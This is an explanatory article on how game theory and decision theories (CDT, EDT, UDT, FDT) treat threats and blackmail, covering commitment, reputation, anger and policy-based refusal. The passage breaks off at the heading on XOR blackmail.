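# How decision theory can let agents coordinate and refuse threats, and where standard game theory fails

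## Threats as games, and the rules agents use to choose

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one agent's best choice depends on what other agents choose. Decision theory is the study of how a single agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Both apply to threats. A kidnapper who demands a ransom, or a plaintiff who files a hopeless lawsuit to win a settlement, tries to change someone's choice by threatening harm if they refuse, and usually stands to lose something by inflicting that harm. A threat, as the term is used here, is a commitment to harm a target unless it complies, where carrying out the harm also leaves the threatener worse off and serves only to change the target's choice.

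Whether a threat succeeds depends on how each side reasons about the other. In the standard analysis, a threatener who can bind itself to punish refusal can extract concessions from a target that always picks the best act available at the moment. Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed other decision rules, chiefly updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Under these rules, an agent chooses a general policy toward threats and refuses to give in, which can remove the reason to threaten it. Critics doubt that refusing is rational once a threat is under way, and a threatener might adopt its own policy of not backing down.

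### The letter game

A threatener may send a target a letter demanding 60. The target can pay or refuse. If it refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat or drop it.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener sends no letter | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | +60 | −60 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −20 | −100 |
| The target refuses and the threatener drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

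The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each agent wants each outcome. For some purposes only their order matters, but here their size matters too because agents will have to weigh chances. For example, a 60 percent chance of losing 100 is exactly as bad for the target as a certain loss of 60. Utilities also cover everything an agent cares about, not just money. If the threatener enjoyed revenge, its payoff for carrying out the threat would not be −20, and the game would be a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* warns that a "solution" that alters the payoffs without saying so does not solve the original game.

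Game theorists draw such a situation as a game tree, with a branching point wherever an agent has to move. In the letter game, there are three branching points. The threatener sends the letter or doesn't, the target pays or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener carries out the threat or drops it. A strategy specifies an action for every point where the agent might have to move, including points that the agent's own earlier choices rule out. So a threatener's strategy has to include what it would do after a refusal, even if the target pays.

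A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the threatener's strategy is to send the letter and carry out the threat if refused, and the target's strategy is to pay. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the threatener gets 60, the most it can get, and the target loses 60 but would lose 100 if it switched to refusing. In another equilibrium, the threatener sends nothing and would drop any threat, and the target would refuse any letter. Both get 0, and neither could gain by switching alone, because the target has no letter to respond to and the threatener would be refused if it sent one.

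The equilibrium with payment depends on the threatener carrying out the threat after a refusal, even though doing so would give it −20 instead of 0. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, finds the same flaw in a game between a challenger that may enter a market and an incumbent that may fight it. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, yet the incumbent would do better by giving way if the challenger did enter. Neither threat is tested in these equilibria, because the challenger stays out and the target pays.

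Backward induction removes the flaw by solving the game tree from the end. After a refusal, the threatener would get −20 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it, so it drops it. The target foresees this and refuses, since paying would lose it 60 and refusing loses it nothing. The threatener therefore expects 0 whether or not it sends the letter, and if sending costs anything at all, it doesn't send it. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every part of it that could follow some sequence of moves. The equilibrium with payment is not subgame-perfect, because its strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium in the part of the game that begins after a refusal.

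A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out when the time came. The threatener in the letter game cannot make a credible threat without some way of binding itself. The target's loss of 100 does not affect this. If that loss were 1,000, or if the threatener's own loss were 1 instead of 20, the threatener would still do better by not carrying out the threat. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lectures on deterrence, likewise rejects the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the agent who executes it.

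If rational threateners send no letters, it is unclear what a target should conclude when a letter arrives. Backward induction requires the target to predict a rational choice from an agent that has just made an irrational one. The usual solution, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975, is to assume a small chance that any agent acts by mistake. The target can then treat the letter as a mistake and still expect a rational choice at the next step. It could also conclude that the threatener is not rational, enjoys the harm, or has bound itself in some way. These explanations favour different replies, and a threatener may try to encourage the ones that favour payment.

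### What commitment changes

Now suppose the threatener binds itself before sending the letter, so that a refusal automatically leads to the harm, and the target knows this. The threatener can no longer drop the threat, so the target must choose between losing 60 by paying and losing 100 by refusing, and it pays. The threatener foresees this and sends the letter.

By giving up an option, the threatener has raised its payoff from 0 to 60. This can happen because the target's choice depends on which options the threatener still has. An agent choosing alone could not gain this way, since it can ignore any option it dislikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a landowner who wants a neighbour's plot and threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant beside it. The plant would also hurt the landowner, so the neighbour can ignore the threat. The landowner then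 signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if the landowner buys the plot, and this gives the neighbour a reason to sell.

Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment*, notes for a course on behavioural economics, that a commitment of this kind has to be observable and irreversible. If the target cannot see the commitment, the threatener could claim to have made one when it has not. If the threatener can undo it, the players are still in the original game. Slantchev's example of a commitment that nobody could observe is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would retaliate automatically for any nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, and which the Soviets had not told the Americans about. A real automatic system sensitive enough to catch every attack will also sometimes react to a false alarm.

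Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that threats are implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener. He listed four remedies: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or be (or appear to be) irrational. In the letter game, if the threatener deposits 30 with a third party and loses the deposit by backing down, dropping the threat costs 30 and carrying it out costs 20, so it will carry it out. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses nuisance lawsuits to show how a plaintiff can also gain by sinking costs early. If the threatener in the letter game has paid its 20 in advance and cannot get it back, it no longer saves anything by backing down.

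Ellsberg's remaining two methods work because the target does not have to be certain that the threatener will carry out the threat. If the target thinks this will happen with probability *p*, it loses 100*p* on average by refusing and 60 by paying, so it does better to pay whenever *p* is above 0.6. A threatener with a modest reputation for madness might still succeed by demanding less. At *p* = 0.3, the target loses 30 on average by refusing, so it would rather pay 25.

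### Causal and evidential decision theory

So far the target has picked whatever leaves it better off. Most decision theorists make this idea exact by saying that an agent should maximize expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. They disagree about how to interpret "if the agent performs the act."

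Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In the notation of *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a CDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of E(V | do(*a*), *x*), where V is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, and "do" means setting the act directly and updating only the things it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. She has forgotten that studying changes her chance of passing. A target facing a committed threatener can stop the harm by paying. It would make the student's mistake if it reasoned that the harm will either come or not, and that in both cases it would be 60 better off for not having paid.

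An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) treats each possible act as evidence and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so it maximizes E(V | *a*, *x*), without the "do" of causal decision theory. Informally, it chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn that it was going to perform. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, because an act is normally evidence for its own effects. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, for instance when another agent thinks so similarly that one agent's choice is evidence of the other's.

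In the letter game, CDT and EDT give the same verdicts, which depend on whether the threatener is committed. If the threatener remains free to back down, an agent following either rule refuses, since it expects no harm to follow. If the threatener is visibly bound, the agent pays. It has already seen the letter, so its choice gives no further evidence about whether a letter will come. Only the harm still depends on the choice, and refusing would cause it. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares state that CDT and EDT agree whenever everything correlated with the act is correlated because the act causes it.

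Their own example of a committed threat has much higher stakes. A blackmailer starts a computer program that will publish information ruinous to both sides, costing each $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer cannot stop the program once it is running, but predicts perfectly who will pay and starts it only against those people. Victims who follow CDT or EDT pay. Yet given the chance beforehand, they would have spent money to bind themselves to refuse, because the blackmailer would then not have started the program against them.

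### Three other games

The **Prisoner's Dilemma** is the usual example of a game in which CDT and EDT recommend different choices. Two suspects each choose between silence (cooperating with the other) and confession (defecting). In the version in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where utility is minus the years in prison, both get −1 if both stay silent and −5 if both confess; if only one confesses, that one gets 0 and the other −8. Confessing is better whatever the other suspect does, so an agent following CDT confesses, and two such agents get −5 each. If each suspect is instead 80 percent confident that the other will choose as it does, the evidential expected utility of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and that of silence is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4. An agent following EDT therefore stays silent, and would do so at any confidence above two thirds.

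In **Chicken**, two drivers head straight at each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 10 and −10. If both go straight, each gets −100. In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and the payoffs don't favour either driver. In a third, each goes straight with probability 0.1, for an average payoff of −1. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel before the other has committed to anything gets 10, but if both drivers do this, they crash. Slantchev solves a military crisis with the same structure, where mutual escalation gives each side −5, and finds that a side which removes its own option of backing down raises its expected payoff from −0.2 to 1.

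In the **Ultimatum Game**, one player proposes how to split 10 units and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, the responder should accept any positive amount, so if offers must be in whole units, the proposer can offer 1 and keep 9. Here the responder would benefit from commitment, because if it could publicly bind itself in advance to refuse anything below 5, the proposer's best offer would be 5. Without commitment, the responder has the same problem as the threatener with its letter, since refusing a low offer means giving up that amount and gaining nothing in return.

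## Why standard game theory yields to a committed threatener

Standard theory tells the target in the letter game to ignore a threatener that is free to back down, but to pay one that has really bound itself. The argument for paying has four premises:

1. The threatener has bound itself, so a refusal will bring the harm.
2. The letter and the commitment lie in the past, and nothing the target does now can undo them.
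3. Paying costs the target 60, and refusing costs it 100.
4. A rational agent chooses whichever available act has the best expected consequences.

The two verdicts are consistent, since both rest on the principle that an agent should choose the best act still open to it. Once a threatener has bound itself, it has no choice left to make, so the principle applies only to the target. Threateners can predict which targets will follow the principle. A threatener gains 60 by writing to one of these targets and loses 20 by writing to one that is certain to refuse, so it writes only to the first kind. Targets that follow the principle therefore end up with −60, while those certain to refuse end up with 0. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows a fault in the theory or only that some situations penalize rational agents.

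Economists have mostly kept the principle and looked for other reasons a target might refuse in real conflicts. The main candidates are a commitment of its own, a reputation, a continuing relationship with the threatener, and anger.

### The advantage of binding oneself

The classic account of why commitment helps a bargainer is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling starts from bargains in which both sides would accept any price within some range rather than lose the deal. Each side knows the other could always concede a little more, so nothing in the situation settles the price. A side gains the advantage if it can make itself unable to concede more.

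Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, so the buyer would refuse. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price. The seller's only alternative is to offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party might agree, since it earns nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the bet works best if the seller can't easily reach the third party.

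Schelling also imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. There the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. Wealth, intelligence and the ability to withstand losses don't help, and may hurt. A bargainer gains by being unable to receive messages, because the other side's commitment then can't deter them. But if binding offers are sent by mail, two may cross, leaving both sides committed to incompatible prices.

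Throwing the steering wheel out of the car in Chicken works the same way. Zagare (2013) points out in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* that neither player in Chicken has a credible threat, since each would rather give way than collide. Throwing out the wheel makes a driver's threat credible, and the other driver swerves for the same reason that the target pays.

### Commitment by the target

Commitment can also help the victim of a threat. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. Giving up the gold looks unwise, because the family could identify the robber's car and he might kill them all to prevent it. Ignoring the threat looks just as bad, because he might kill one child to show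 that he is serious. The man swallows a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and invites him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and asks for more.

No threat can now make the man open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because a man in this state is unlikely to note down the car's number. Parfit concludes that it is rational for the man to make himself irrational, even though what he does under the drug is irrational.

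The drug helps because the robber can still change his mind. If he had set an unstoppable device to kill the children unless the safe opened, the drug would only have guaranteed their deaths. In the letter game, too, the target has to bind itself before the threatener does. If the target deposits 41 with a third party and forfeits the deposit by paying, it loses 101 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it will refuse. A threatener that learns of the deposit before binding itself has no reason to send the letter. If the threatener has already bound itself and sent the letter, the deposit is useless and the target loses 100. Like Schelling's bet, the deposit can also fail because the target might persuade the third party to return it once the letter arrives.

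### The chain-store paradox

A target that expects many threats seems to have another reason to refuse. Suppose twenty threateners can write to it in turn, each after committing to carry out its threat and seeing how the target treated the earlier ones. Paying them all would cost 1,200. Refusing the first five would cost 500, and if the other fifteen then gave up, the target would save 700.

Backward induction implies that a target facing twenty threateners in turn can't deter later ones by refusing earlier ones. When the twentieth letter arrives, there are no later threateners to deter, so the target pays, whatever it did before. The twentieth threatener therefore writes regardless of the target's record. Refusing the nineteenth letter would then deter nobody, so the target pays that one too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth letter and so on back to the first, so all twenty threateners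 write and the target pays every time.

This is the chain-store paradox, named after the example in Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If one enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both sides. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986) gives the store a payoff of 5 in a town that no competitor enters, 2 if it shares the market and 0 in a price war. Sharing all twenty markets would earn the store 40. If it instead fought the first seven competitors and the next nine stayed away, it would have earned 45 with four towns left. Yet backward induction leads every competitor to enter and the store to share every market.

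Few people would expect a real chain store to behave like this, or its competitors to count on it. Selten himself called the disagreement between the theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people act.

### How a small doubt restores deterrence

The backward induction above requires everyone to be certain that the target would pay the last letter. Kreps and Wilson relaxed this assumption in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). In their model, competitors think there is a small chance that the store is "strong," meaning it prefers fighting to sharing. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early, because sharing even once would reveal that it is not strong. Milgrom and Roberts likewise found in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) that price wars against early competitors can be rational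 because of the reputation they create.

The letter game with bound threateners has the same structure, with the target in the place of the store. A threatener writes only if it puts the chance of refusal at 75 percent or less, since at 75 percent its possible gain of 60 and loss of 20 balance. A strong target is certain to refuse. By Bayes' rule, each refusal of a letter that was worth writing therefore multiplies the probability that the target is strong by at least 1/0.75, or four thirds. Twenty-five such refusals would push a probability of one in a thousand above 1, which is impossible, so only a limited number of threateners can find it worth writing, however long the series is. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, with these payoffs and an initial probability of one in a thousand that the target is strong, threateners stay silent until only 24 of them remain. In Kreps and Wilson's own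 example, each fought entry at least doubles the probability, and the same initial probability deters competitors while more than ten rounds remain.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that deterrence could work even if every competitor knew the store was ordinary, as long as they were unsure whether the others knew it.

But reputation works only if later threateners see what happened to earlier ones and the target cares enough about the future. With the letter game's payoffs, a target that values each round at less than 40 percent of the one before pays when it receives its first letter. Slantchev adds that the interaction has to continue for a long time and that a reputation has to carry over from one dispute to the next. Reputation is also fragile, because in the model a single payment convinces every later threatener that the target is ordinary, and they all send letters.

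A threatener can use the same mechanism. Suppose it cannot bind itself but faces a long series of targets, who think there is one chance in a thousand that it enjoys carrying out threats. A target refuses only if it puts the chance of punishment at 60 percent or less, so each punished refusal multiplies the estimated chance that the threatener enjoys punishing by at least 1/0.6. With the letter game's payoffs, every target pays until only 13 remain. The threatener needs a shorter series than the target did to profit from the same amount of doubt. Kreps and Wilson find that if the same two parties meet repeatedly and each has doubts about the other, they fight a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give in first.

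Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing which small doubt to assume, and they noted that game theory does not help in making that choice. Trockel objected that adding the doubt does not resolve the paradox in Selten's original game. He instead models the store as choosing its response before it learns whether a competitor has entered. A plan to fight costs the store nothing if nobody enters, and a competitor that expects a fight stays out, so deterrence is an equilibrium even when competitors are certain of the store's preferences. Trockel does not find this equilibrium plausible for a single town, but he thinks it becomes more plausible as the number of towns grows.

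### Repeated play and the folk theorem

Backward induction also fails if there is no last round to start from. Suppose one threatener and one target play the letter game indefinitely, and the threatener can bind itself in each round. The target could refuse every letter, with both sides expecting that if it ever pays, it will have to pay in every later round. The target then loses an extra 40 once by refusing a letter, but would lose 60 in every later round by paying. If it gives each round at least 40 percent of the weight of the one before, it refuses, so the threatener doesn't write.

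This is an equilibrium, but so is the pattern in which the threatener writes in every round and the target always pays. Under what game theorists call the folk theorem, roughly, almost any pattern of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Repeating the game therefore makes refusal possible, but no more likely than payment.

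Repetition can even make threats succeed where they would fail in a single round. Suppose the threatener cannot bind itself, but both sides expect the target to stop paying for good if a refusal ever goes unpunished. By punishing a refusal, the threatener loses 20 now but keeps an income of 60 in each later round. If it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one, it will punish, so the target pays.

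This works only if the threatener can inflict the harm again and again. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) cite Steven Shavell and Kathryn Spier's finding that, without a binding commitment, a blackmailer cannot extract anything with a threat that would also hurt the blackmailer to carry out, even if the interaction never ends. Schwarz and Sonin explain that such a blackmailer fails if it can do the harm only once or a fixed number of times. A blackmailer can instead visibly take a small risk of disaster, as when one country fires over another's head. It can do this repeatedly, and in some equilibria it gets everything the victim would give up to avoid the disaster.

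### Anger

People often punish others at a cost to themselves, even when they have nothing to gain later. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) explains this through anger that depends on what a person expected. In one version of the paper's game, the first player can share, keeping $7 and giving the second player $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. If the first player grabs, the second can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

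The second player's frustration is the difference between the payoff it expected and the best it can still get. If it expected $13 and can now get only $3, its frustration is 10. The model multiplies this by the first player's money and by a number θ, which measures how prone the second player is to anger, and subtracts the result from the second player's utility. Accepting leaves the first player with $17, so it is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to the second player, while punishing is worth 0. The second player punishes if θ is above 3/170, about 0.018. If it had expected the first player to grab, it would feel no frustration and would accept.

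The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which the first player shares because it fears punishment and one in which it grabs and isn't punished. A threat can move the players to the sharing equilibrium. Once the second player has threatened to punish and thinks the first player believes the threat, the second player expects $13, so a grab will make it angry enough to follow through. In the experiment that accompanies the model, players who had made a threat punished more often.

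The same model can be applied to extortion if the payoffs in the letter game are amounts of money. A target that expected no letter has a frustration of 60 when one arrives, because the best it can now do is pay. It refuses if θ is above 1/120. A target that expected the letter feels no frustration and pays. But anger can also help the threatener. If the threatener was counting on the 60, a refusal frustrates it just as much, and it will carry out the threat without any commitment if its own θ is above 1/300. Its threshold is lower than the target's because punishing costs it only 20 and takes 100 from the target.

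### A single threat with high stakes

None of these remedies is certain to help against a single threat with high stakes. Suppose the threatener still demands 60, but the harm is now 10,000 instead of 100. Refusing leaves the target 9,940 worse off than paying, so it would have to deter at least 166 later letters to make up the difference. If the threat will never recur, or if the target would not survive the harm, there are no later letters to deter. The threatener is also harder to deter in a single encounter. It would have to think the target more than 75 percent likely to refuse, whereas in a long series a doubt of one in a thousand could keep it from writing.

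Anger helps less as the harm grows. With a harm of 10,000, the target needs a θ above 2, about 250 times the earlier figure. A lower θ would be enough if carrying out the threat also hurt the threatener badly, because an angry target counts the threatener's loss as a gain. A company or a computer program may feel no anger at all.

The target could have committed to refusing in advance, but only if it foresaw the threat, had a way to commit, and could show the threatener its commitment in time. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, the victims can no longer do this once the program is running. A victim who expects no further demands, feels no anger and has made no commitment can justify refusing only by rejecting the principle that a rational agent chooses the best act still available to it.

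## Choosing a policy instead of an act: how updateless and functional decision theories refuse

An agent that picks the best act still open to it takes the letter as given. It could instead choose a policy, a rule for how to act on each possible observation. It would pick the policy that leaves it best off overall, considering that threateners may foresee its response. A policy of refusing can deter threateners from sending letters, but the agent must also refuse if a letter does arrive, even though paying would then be cheaper.

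Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) turn this idea into a general rule for making decisions. They grew out of attempts to solve a puzzle that doesn't involve threats.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has already gone, and the agent may now take box B alone or both boxes.

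An agent following EDT treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor did. Taking box B alone has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes box B alone. An agent following CDT reasons that its choice cannot change what is in box B, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 however likely box B is to be full. The agent takes both, and because the predictor has usually foreseen this, it usually leaves with $1,000. Causal decision theorists typically reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

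The target in the letter game knows more than this agent does, because it can infer from the letter what the threatener predicted. A variant of the puzzle with transparent boxes comes closer to the target's position. The predictor now fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. An agent that sees two full boxes is certain to gain $1,000 by taking both, so CDT and EDT now both recommend doing so. The predictor knows this, so CDT and EDT agents almost always find box B empty. Similarly, paying is the better act for a target that has received the letter, but the threatener sent the letter because the target was expected to pay.

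### From timeless to updateless decision theory

Many things correlate with an agent's choice without being predictions of it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives the example of a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people more likely to chew gum. Chewing gum is evidence that someone has the gene, but the gum itself gives a little protection, so everyone does better to chew it. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99 percent of those who don't.

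An agent following CDT would commit beforehand to taking only box B if it could, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. But it would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because avoiding gum would not remove the gene.

Yudkowsky explains the difference by how the predictor works. If the predictor simulates the agent, the simulation and the agent run the same computation, so they must produce the same result. An agent following timeless decision theory therefore asks which result would be best, given that it will appear everywhere the computation runs. Yudkowsky describes this procedure in words and leaves the formal version for later.

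Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, had already proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), partly because Yudkowsky's theory was still unpublished. Dai treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, possibly in several places. The agent works out how the world would run if its program returned each possible output, then returns the one whose consequences it prefers. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not first revise its probabilities based on the input.

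This matters in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it has nothing to gain by paying. Dai's agent still counts the tails case. If the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so Dai's agent pays.

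McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the theory out as a formula. In its later version, known as UDT1.1, the agent computes the following for every policy *f* and adopts the policy with the highest result:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *h*) × U(*h*), summed over all histories *h*

- *f* is a policy, which assigns an output to every input the agent might receive.
- *h* is a complete history of how the world might go.
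- M(*f*, *h*) is the probability that the world would go that way if the agent's policy were *f*.
- U(*h*) is the utility of that history to the agent.
- EU(*f*) is the expected utility of the policy.

Once the agent has found the best policy, it does what that policy prescribes for the input it has received. In the letter game, suppose the threatener predicts perfectly and writes only to targets that would pay. A target whose policy is to pay is then certain to receive the letter and lose 60, while one whose policy is to refuse receives no letter and loses nothing. The target therefore adopts the policy of refusing, and the formula includes no step for reconsidering if a letter arrives.

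Dai's original version instead chose the best output for each input separately. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows why this can fail. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers only the side it sees may take $10 if it believes it would have taken $10 on the other side. An agent that compares whole policies takes $20 on both sides.

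LessWrong describes UDT as partly a rejection of subgame perfection, the test that ruled out the equilibrium with payment in the letter game. In its example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, she only loses by keeping her word. But if people seldom steal from someone who is known to keep such promises, the policy may be worth the occasional loss. A threatener that chooses by policy can reason the same way, so the theory does not automatically favour the targets of threats.

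### Functional decision theory

FDT keeps Yudkowsky's idea that an agent should reason about the result of its computation, and gives it a form close to that of CDT. Its central notion is subjunctive dependence, which links two events if both depend on the output of the same procedure, whether or not one causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too, although no signal passes between them. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green calculator instead.

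An agent following FDT imagines its own procedure giving a different output, and changes everything that depends on that output. This includes other people's predictions, as far as they reflect the way the agent thinks. The rule is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the *a* with the highest value of E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, and *G* is a graph of logical and causal dependencies. V, *a* and *x* are as in the formula for CDT, and E means expected value. "Do" now changes everything that depends on the variable it sets, whether logically or causally. On the left, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the action the agent chooses. Inside the brackets, the same expression is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of the agent's own procedure.

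FDT changes CDT's formula, E(V | do(*a*), *x*), in two ways. First, the agent sets the output of its decision procedure instead of its physical act, which also changes any accurate prediction of that act. Second, the agent uses the observation *x* to pick out which output to set, such as what the procedure returns when a letter has arrived. A CDT agent takes *x* as settled and asks what will follow, but an FDT agent can ask whether the letter would have arrived at all if that output had been different.

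This version of the formula chooses a single action. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does, but they say the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. A deeper difference from UDT is that Dai preferred to treat the agent's output as evidence, as EDT does, while FDT sets a variable in a graph, as CDT does.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares call their case of the computer program, which the blackmailer starts only after predicting payment, "mechanical blackmail." When the letter arrives, agents following the three theories imagine different consequences:

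| Theory | If the victim pays | If the victim refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | The program is running, and the victim loses $1,000 | The program is running, and the victim loses $1,000,000 |
| EDT | The program is running, and the victim loses $1,000 | The program is running, and the victim loses $1,000,000 |
| FDT | The blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program, and the victim loses $1,000 | The blackmailer predicts refusal and doesn't start the program, and the victim loses nothing |

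CDT and EDT agents take the running program as given, so they pay. An FDT agent considers what its decision procedure outputs when it receives a letter, and the blackmailer's prediction depends on that output. If the output were "refuse," the blackmailer would have predicted it and not run the program. The agent therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends it a letter.

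When an agent following FDT holds the letter and considers refusing, it imagines that the letter never came. This can look like wishful thinking, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent following CDT also imagines something impossible when it considers refusing, namely that a perfect predictor has made a mistake. Since neither scenario can happen as described, they judge the theories by results, and the agent following FDT keeps its money.

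The argument for refusing does not depend on perfect prediction. Suppose the blackmailer always recognizes a victim who would pay, but has a 0.09 percent chance of mistaking a victim who would refuse for one who would pay. A policy of paying always costs $1,000. A policy of refusing costs 0.09% × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so the agent refuses. It still refuses if the letter arrives, even though it then knows the blackmailer has made a mistake, and it loses $1,000,000. If the chance of a mistake were above 0.1 percent, refusing would cost more than $1,000 on average, and an agent following FDT would pay.

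### What choosing by policy adds

Choosing by policy and recognizing subjunctive dependence are separate ideas, and a blackmail target may need both. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows the difference with two further blackmail cases.

In "counterfactual blackmail," a researcher obtains the source code of an artificial agent that trades stocks, and can use it to predict perfectly what the agent will do. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the stock market and cost both of them at least $150 million. If the researcher releases the virus, the agent has a day to stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher releases it only if the agent is sure to pay.

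Once the virus is out, an agent following CDT pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. A variant of CDT chooses the best policy in advance and then sticks to it. An agent following this variant adopts a policy of refusing, because that policy would cause the researcher to predict refusal and not release the virus. Choosing by policy is enough here, even though the agent still reasons only about causes, and the agent doesn't need a contract or a deposit with a third party to bind it.

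Soares and Fallenstein describe such an agent as behaving as if it could not tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. The researcher must predict what the agent would do on seeing the virus, so the agent's reasoning occurs first in the prediction, where it can still prevent the attack, and perhaps again in reality, where it is too late.

In "retro blackmail," the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. It would benefit from rewriting itself so that it could never pay, because the researcher would predict this from the original code and would not release the virus.

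The policy-choosing variant of CDT fails in this case. Its agent reasons that the researcher's prediction comes from the old code, which the agent can no longer affect. If the old code leads the researcher to predict refusal, there will be no attack whatever the agent does now. If it leads the researcher to predict payment, the researcher will attack, and the agent would rather be free to pay $100 million than lose $150 million. So the agent doesn't modify itself, and the researcher foresees this and attacks. On one way of drawing the causal graph, the agent would even pay $49 million to stop someone from making it unable to pay.

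The agent has missed that the prediction and its own decision come from the same procedure. If it decides to rewrite itself, an accurate prediction from the old code will show it doing so. An agent that recognizes this dependence rewrites itself or refuses, and the researcher has no reason to attack. Choosing by policy stops the agent from treating the threat as settled, and accounting for subjunctive dependence stops it from treating an old but accurate prediction that way.

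### XOR blackmail

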